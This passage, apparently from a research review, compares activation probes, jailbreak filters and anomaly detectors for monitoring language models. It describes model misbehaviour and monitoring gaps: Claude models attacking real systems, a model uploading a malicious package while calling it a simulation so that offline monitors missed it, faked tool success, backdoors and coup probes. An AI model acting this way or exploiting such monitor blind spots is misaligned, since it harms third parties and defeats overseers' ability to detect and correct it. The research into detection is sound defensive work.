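where zₜ is the averaged score there. With scores of −3 and 3 at two positions, the second gets more than 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the innocent opening a low score almost without penalty. In a harmless one, most of the penalty falls on the highest score, which is where a false alarm would occur. Both the averaging and the weighting improved the probe, and the combination worked best.

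The probe reads every layer of Claude instead of one layer in the middle. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break such filters, it let through about 1.4% of attacks, and versions that read fewer layers let through more. It was nearly as good as the Haiku classifier but flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

Cunningham and colleagues also provide some evidence that a probe seems to complement a text classifier better than a second text classifier does. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than another text classifier's scores did, although all three were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. The mistakes of the probe and the Haiku classifier were still not fully independent.

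The developers ran the full system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, Haiku, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those refusals would presumably have been correct, so the system would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of all queries.

The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on everything, though some of that saving came from other engineering improvements. It used about an eighth of the compute of the previous two-stage system, whose first stage was a small language model instead of a probe.

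People also spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no method that drew out detailed answers to all eight test questions. Cunningham and colleagues call this their most robust system so far. But attackers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts against the previous system, a rate that would predict 1.7 in 198,000, so finding one is not clear evidence of better protection. There is much stronger evidence that the new system uses less compute.

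### Misuse by users and treachery by the model

Both companies built these systems to stop people from misusing a model, so the attacker is the user, and the model has no reason to hide anything from the probe. Developers can collect thousands of forbidden requests or hire people to write more, and they can pay others to attack the filter and report what worked. They can't do any of this for a model's first attempt to deceive them. A model that quietly sabotaged a safety experiment might also never mention weapons or cyberattacks.

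A misuse filter can still catch some misaligned behaviour, because an action such as breaking into a company's database looks like a cyberattack whether the user or the model initiated it. Anthropic found incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers on these cases and found that they would have blocked all three of the main incidents.

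For subtler misconduct, developers rely mainly on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. Shah and Flynn write in *Securing the future of AI agents* (2026) that Google DeepMind monitors this reasoning today and may need to inspect models' inner workings if models learn to hide their reasoning. The *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) lists activation monitoring among advanced safeguards for future models. Shah and Farquhar's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* mentions probes in production only as protection against misuse. Adding those probes was "quite a complex change" because it affected many parts of the software that runs Gemini.

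Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to catch harmful actions. The main evidence is the incident Anthropic found most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later tested its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, on transcripts of this and other incidents. They missed this one because the model's reasoning led them to classify the events as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour.

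A probe might help in such a case because it does not rely on the model's written account. Anthropic examined activations during its investigation and found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. This evidence is far too weak for a company to base an automatic alarm on. The model's biased reasoning may also have shaped its activations, in which case a probe for dishonesty might not have triggered.

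False alarms in this area often come from real but innocent problems. Google DeepMind has used a prototype monitor to analyse a million tasks by coding agents. According to Shah and Flynn, most of the events it flagged came from agents that had misunderstood a request or were too eager to complete it, with no hostile intent. Developers may still want to know about these errors, for example when an agent deletes the wrong files. But a probe meant to detect hostile intent would have to distinguish it from such errors, or they would cause most of its alarms.

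Monitors can also affect the models they watch. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for risky training environments that the company modified to avoid encouraging the model to evade it. Anthropic has also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its agents.

### When the monitored model changes

A probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model. Companies often update a model after release, and the activations the probe uses may then represent something different.

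Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether probes still work after a model is updated, using two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained probes on the original models to detect harmful prompts, high stakes, personal information, and prompts that a model should refuse. Duan then tested the same probes, without retraining them, after various updates to the models, for a total of 2,520 comparisons.

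Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of comparisons. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) did so in 43% to 54%. The worst results came from fine-tuning a model that had already been quantized.

The simple model used earlier for sleeper agents, AUROC = Φ(D·c/√2), offers a possible explanation. Suppose the harmful and harmless activations are 3.3 standard deviations apart (D = 3.3) and the probe points straight from one group to the other (c = 1). Its AUROC is 0.99. If fine-tuning changes the direction between the groups but not the distance, and the probe is not retrained, its AUROC falls to 0.95 at c = 0.7 and 0.88 at c = 0.5.

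Updates hurt recall at a low false positive rate more than the AUROC suggests. For the high-stakes probes, the median change over all updates was −0.014 in AUROC, but about −12 percentage points in recall at a 1% false positive rate. An update can also make an old threshold wrong even if the ranking stays perfect. For example, if an update raised every score by half a standard deviation, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate would produce 3.4%, assuming the harmless scores are normally distributed.

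The type of probe mattered as much as the type of update. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 57% of comparisons, compared with 8% for refusal probes. Fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal probes fairly stable, so a developer cannot assume that the probe for the changed behaviour is most at risk. Duan could partly predict, from information available before the update, which probes would fail, which would help a developer decide what to test first.

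The damage was easy to repair. In a separate set of tests, adjusting for the shift in activations restored all 111 probes that needed repair, without new labelled examples. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models also recovered most of the lost performance, so the activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. The models were small and their fine-tuning was fairly light. Replacing a model with a new generation could change the activations much more.

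Duan recommends checking probes after every round of fine-tuning. This is routine for a misuse filter, because the developer can run the same forbidden requests through the new model. The developer of a coup probe could repeat the test only with invented coup attempts, and the updated model might represent those much as it did before but represent its own plans differently.

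## Probes and anomaly detection side by side

An anomaly detector needs no examples of harm, real or invented. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse detection is without them. They compared a linear probe trained on labelled harmful examples with several outlier detectors trained only on safe ones. All of them used the same activations, taken from six open models at the last token of each response. The harmful cases were requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreak attacks.

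On the five larger models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99, and the best outlier detector's was between 0.90 and 0.94. The gap was much wider when each monitor flagged 5% of safe responses. At that rate, the probe caught at least 90% of harmful responses on every larger model, while the best outlier detector caught between 46% and 73%. Chen and colleagues treat the probe's result as an upper bound, because it depends on developers already knowing what the harm will look like.

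### What each method has to know

| | Probe | Activation-outlier detector | Explanation-based detector (not built) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs in advance | Labelled examples of harm, or of something that stands in for it | A broad trusted set | A trusted set, an explanation of the model's behaviour on it, and a way to divide that explanation into reasons |
| Raises the alarm when | The activation lies far along one learned direction | The activation lies far from the trusted ones in any direction | The normal reasons do not account for the output |
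| New kinds of harm | Caught if they resemble the training examples internally | Caught if they make the activations unusual | Caught, in theory, if the model produces them by unusual means |
| Harmless novelty | Flagged if it resembles harm | Often flagged | Possibly flagged |
| Extra cost per case | Almost none | Usually small | Unknown |
| Possible place | Every action | Choosing cases for review | Checking cases whose outputs people cannot judge |
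| Status | In products, against misuse | Experiments | Theory |

All three methods also need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model may not have. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes the choice in such cases as one between monitoring an agent's telemetry, the record of what it does as it works, and having no monitoring. Its monitors learn only from the telemetry of healthy runs, so the idea behind anomaly detection still applies when nobody can read the activations.

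### An example with two numbers

Suppose each activation has two numbers, x and y. On normal data, they are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviations of 3 and 1. The developers have examples of one kind of harm, which raises y, so their probe reads only y and flags any value above 2.33. Their outlier detector uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which here is x²/9 + y², and flags any value above 9.21. Each monitor flags about 1% of normal cases.

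| Activation (x, y) | What it might be | x²/9 + y² | Probe | Outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | A clear case of the known harm | 16 | Alarm | Alarm |
| (12, 0.5) | A new harm, or harmless novelty | 16.25 | No alarm | Alarm |
| (0, 2.6) | A faint case of the known harm | 6.76 | Alarm | No alarm |
| (1, 0.5) | Harm produced by ordinary means | 0.36 | No alarm | No alarm |

The outlier detector gives (12, 0.5) the same score whether the model is sabotaging an experiment or answering its first question in an unfamiliar language, so someone has to examine the case to tell which it is.

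The outlier detector misses (0, 2.6) because its 1% of false alarms is spread over both x and y. When x is 0, y has to exceed 3.03 to set it off, compared with 2.33 for the probe. If the known harm raised y by 3 on average and left x unchanged, the probe would catch about 75% of cases and the outlier detector about 55%.

The developers could raise the alarm whenever either monitor does. This would catch the first three cases in the table and flag about 1.7% of normal cases. The total is less than 2% because some false alarms coincide. The probe would also flag about a quarter of the normal cases that the outlier detector flags, compared with only 1% if the false alarms were independent.

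### New harms and harmless novelty

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested how well monitors detect harms their developers did not foresee. They trained guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on a narrow set of harms. They then tested the models on seven kinds of failure left out of the training data, including extreme flattery, scheming and lying about tool use.

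The outlier detector in this study used the guard's activations, not those of the model that wrote the conversations, so the results are only indirect evidence about probes. However, a guard depends on labelled examples just as a probe does.

With a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, a guard with 9 billion parameters caught 91% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but an average of only 39% across the seven new kinds. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to its score raised the average to 45%. Recall on jailbreaks rose from 46% to 65%, but recall on insecure code only from zero to 1.8%.

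Both monitors mostly missed cases where a tool was missing or a call to it failed, and the assistant pretended that it had worked. In the training data, calls to outside tools always worked and the conversations were safe. A classifier trained on such data can wrongly learn to treat tool calls as a sign of safety. The guard caught 0.6% of these cases, and the combination caught 2.7%. Although the situation was new, the guard's activations were evidently not unusual enough to stand out.

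Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data would solve the problem. They trained a guard on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh. They then compared its recall with the share of cases caught by at least one of six separate guards, each trained on a single extra failure. Training on all six failures together helped considerably with scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference for most of the others. More varied training data is therefore useful, but it cannot be relied on to prepare a guard for unforeseen harms.

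Examples of related harms can still help. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares detectors that use the change in a model's activations from one layer to the next. The best supervised classifier was trained on types of attack other than the one it was tested on. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced the average attack success rate to 5.6%, compared with 9.4% for a detector that used no attack examples.

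The outlier detectors' main weakness is that they flag harmless inputs that are unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's trusted set lowered that rate to 7.6% without reducing recall on the harmful cases.

Chen and colleagues found the same weakness. Their safe data included harmless examples from the same datasets as the harmful test cases, which made the main test easier. When they added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text, one detector's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, and was worse than guessing on three of the six models.

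That detector clusters the safe examples by their sparse autoencoder components and measures how far a new case is from the centre of the nearest cluster. Harmful texts fell into a few clusters, and unfamiliar harmless texts fell into a few mostly different ones, so Chen and colleagues could correct the scores cluster by cluster using labels for 1% of each type. This raised the detector's AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model. A second detector, corrected in the same way, beat the supervised probe on all six models.

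This is probably the best result for outlier detectors in the comparison, but it depends on having labelled examples of harm, and the correction may not work for kinds of harm that fall in other clusters.

### What an explanation-based detector would try to add

The two-number example includes two cases that neither existing method handles well. The outlier detector's output does not show whether (12, 0.5) is harmful, and neither monitor flags (1, 0.5).

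An explanation-based detector would try to trace how the model got from its input to its output. A question in Swahili might produce an unusual activation, but if the model then answers the question in the usual way, a good explanation of normal behaviour would cover that answer and the detector would raise no alarm. The activation at (1, 0.5) looks like thousands of harmless ones, but the model may have produced it by a process that it never uses on trusted data. If so, the explanation would fail and the detector would flag the case.

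ARC has suggested small, harmless tests of this ability. In one, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may not have the answer, or it may have the answer but predict that the character would not. Developers would give the detector only examples of the first kind and see whether it flagged the second. In another test, the model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true, either because it treats the first as true or because it treats the second as true. The written answer is the same in both cases, so the detector would have to tell them apart by the reason behind it.

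These tests are easier than the real task because the developers already know which reason is behind the model's behavior. They also do not address the two main objections to the proposal, that it may flag good but unprecedented solutions and that a scheming model may cooperate and attack for the same reason. If a model produced the harm at (1, 0.5) for its usual reasons, an explanation-based detector would also fail to flag it.

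ARC's current work on estimating a model's behaviour, profiled in Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, concerns a whole distribution of inputs, whereas a monitor has to classify a single input.

### Where each method could sit

The only probe placement in regular use is on every exchange or prompt, where products use probes to detect misuse. Using a coup probe there is still a proposal.

Reviewers could use an anomaly detector to choose which responses to read when they have no examples of the harm. In Chen and colleagues' main test, the best detector on Llama caught 46% of harmful responses and flagged 5% of safe ones. If one response in 10,000 were harmful, reviewers using that detector would read about 1,100 flagged responses for every harmful one they found, compared with about 10,000 if they read at random. This makes the search about nine times as efficient, which is useful for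 finding a first example. The detector would be no use for blocking responses automatically, because it would raise about 50,000 alarms per million responses.

This placement has been only partly tested. Chen and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Johnston and colleagues all scored prepared sets of examples, in which harmful or abnormal cases were common. None of these experiments measured what reviewers would find in live traffic.

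Keenan and colleagues propose using two anomaly detectors in sequence. The first would use little compute to read the activations of every case, with a threshold low enough to catch most candidates. The second, their slow method of making small changes to the model's weights, would check only the cases the first flagged. If the first flagged 1% of a million daily responses, the second would need about three chips instead of the 300 needed to check every response.

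Their own results suggest that this arrangement could miss most backdoored cases. On the backdoor that responded to software engineers, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.554. If its scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that sent 10% of normal cases to the slow method would send only about 14% of the backdoored ones, and the slow method would never check the rest. A more sensitive first detector would help, but nobody would know in advance which one to choose.

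ARC instead suggests that if a detector caught a model turning against its developers, they could shut the model down and retrain it on the case that set off the alarm. ARC acknowledges that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if people cannot judge the flagged case well enough to provide the right training signal.

### Turning reviewed cases into training data

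Reviewers' verdicts could improve both kinds of monitor. Developers would train a probe on the actions confirmed as harmful and add the harmless ones to the anomaly detector's trusted set. In the two-number example, ten confirmed attacks near (12, 0.5) would be enough for developers to see that they need a probe for x as well as y. That probe could then screen every action with little compute.

Researchers have tested parts of this loop. *testing few shot coup probes*, the small experiment with "I HATE YOU" and wrong answers, found that adding a few real examples to invented ones helped modestly. Its author suggests that probes might be little help in catching the first few escape attempts, but that if developers caught some by luck, those might be enough to train good probes. The Swahili result covers the other half of the loop, in which harmless cases go back into the trusted set. Keenan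 and colleagues also suggest giving known anomalies to the detector itself, which would then rate an output as more suspicious if its losses moved together with those of the known anomalies.

These experiments all began with examples that the researchers already had. In practice, the examples would be the ones the anomaly detector had found, which are not a random sample of harm. The detector would find attacks near (12, 0.5) but never those near (1, 0.5). A probe trained on these examples would be more sensitive to the kind of harm already found, but would not necessarily detect any other kind. Reviewing some cases at random would reduce this bias, but with one harmful response in 10,000, collecting examples this way would be slow.

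Adding harmless cases to the trusted set can also weaken a simple outlier detector. Suppose the unusual cases around (12, 0.5) turn out to be harmless and come to make up 10% of the set. The variance of x rises from 9 to about 22. The score of (12, 0.5) falls from 16.25 to about 5.3, which removes the false alarm. But the score of (−10, 0), on the opposite side, also falls, from 11.1 to about 5.8, so the detector would now miss an attack there.

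Chen and colleagues' clusters should reduce this side effect, because a new harmless group can have its own centre without stretching the other clusters. The Swahili examples caused no such loss in Feng and colleagues' tests, but there were only 20, all in one language. A detector that has learned to accept hundreds of harmless anomalies might be less sensitive.

### Whether the methods make the same mistakes

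A pipeline with two monitors works best if one catches what the other misses. Suppose two monitors each catch 95% of easy attacks and 10% of hard ones, and half of all attacks are hard. Each then has a recall of 52.5%. If their misses were independent across all attacks, an alarm from at least one monitor would catch 77% of them. But both tend to miss the hard attacks, so together they catch only 59%, even if their misses are independent within each group.

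Outlier detectors that read activations seem to find the same tasks easy. Johnston and colleagues compared how well different detectors performed across sets of questions and layers. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor was 0.97, but the correlation with a detector that used the estimated effects of attention heads was only 0.60. These correlations measure whether detectors did well on the same tasks, not whether they missed the same individual cases, so they can't be used to calculate the recall of combined detectors.

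Probes probably share some of this pattern. The outlier detectors of Johnston and colleagues worked best where a straight boundary could separate Alice's activations from Bob's, and a linear probe with the right labels would also do well there. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints*, the supervised classifiers and the unsupervised detector relied most on the same late layers. The paper treats this overlap as evidence that the unsupervised method found the right signal. The overlap is also a reason to expect both methods to fail on attacks that leave little trace in those layers.

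The overlap is uneven, however. On the smallest model that Chen and colleagues tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98 and the best outlier detector only 0.79. A straight boundary separated harmful responses from safe ones well, but the two groups were too close together for the harmful responses to look unusual. An outlier detector is therefore unlikely to add much for a harm that a probe already covers. It is useful for harms for which the probe had no suitable examples, such as Bob's false addition, where the generic probe was worse than guessing and the outlier detectors were nearly perfect.

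Feng and colleagues' results give this view some support. In the activations of their 32-billion-parameter guard, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Adding the outlier detector produced the largest relative gains in the guard's recall on failures far from this line, and the smallest on flattery and attempts to control the user, which lay near it. In the two-number example, y would be the line and x the direction away from it. Relative gains can exaggerate the benefit, though, because a guard that catches almost nothing can double its recall by catching slightly more.

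Adding more monitors of the same kind did not help. When Feng and colleagues combined five guards and took the highest score, average recall was 37%, slightly below the 39% of a single guard. The five were trained on the same data, and their outputs were highly correlated.

Keenan and colleagues say their method gives a signal independent of activations. Its success on the software-engineer backdoor is consistent with that, but they leave measuring how independent the signal is to future work. Researchers could test this directly by fixing each monitor's threshold and comparing the number of harmful cases both miss with the number expected by chance. They would need a separate count for each kind of harm, since a probe and an outlier detector could complement each other on jailbreaks and still miss the same acts of sabotage.
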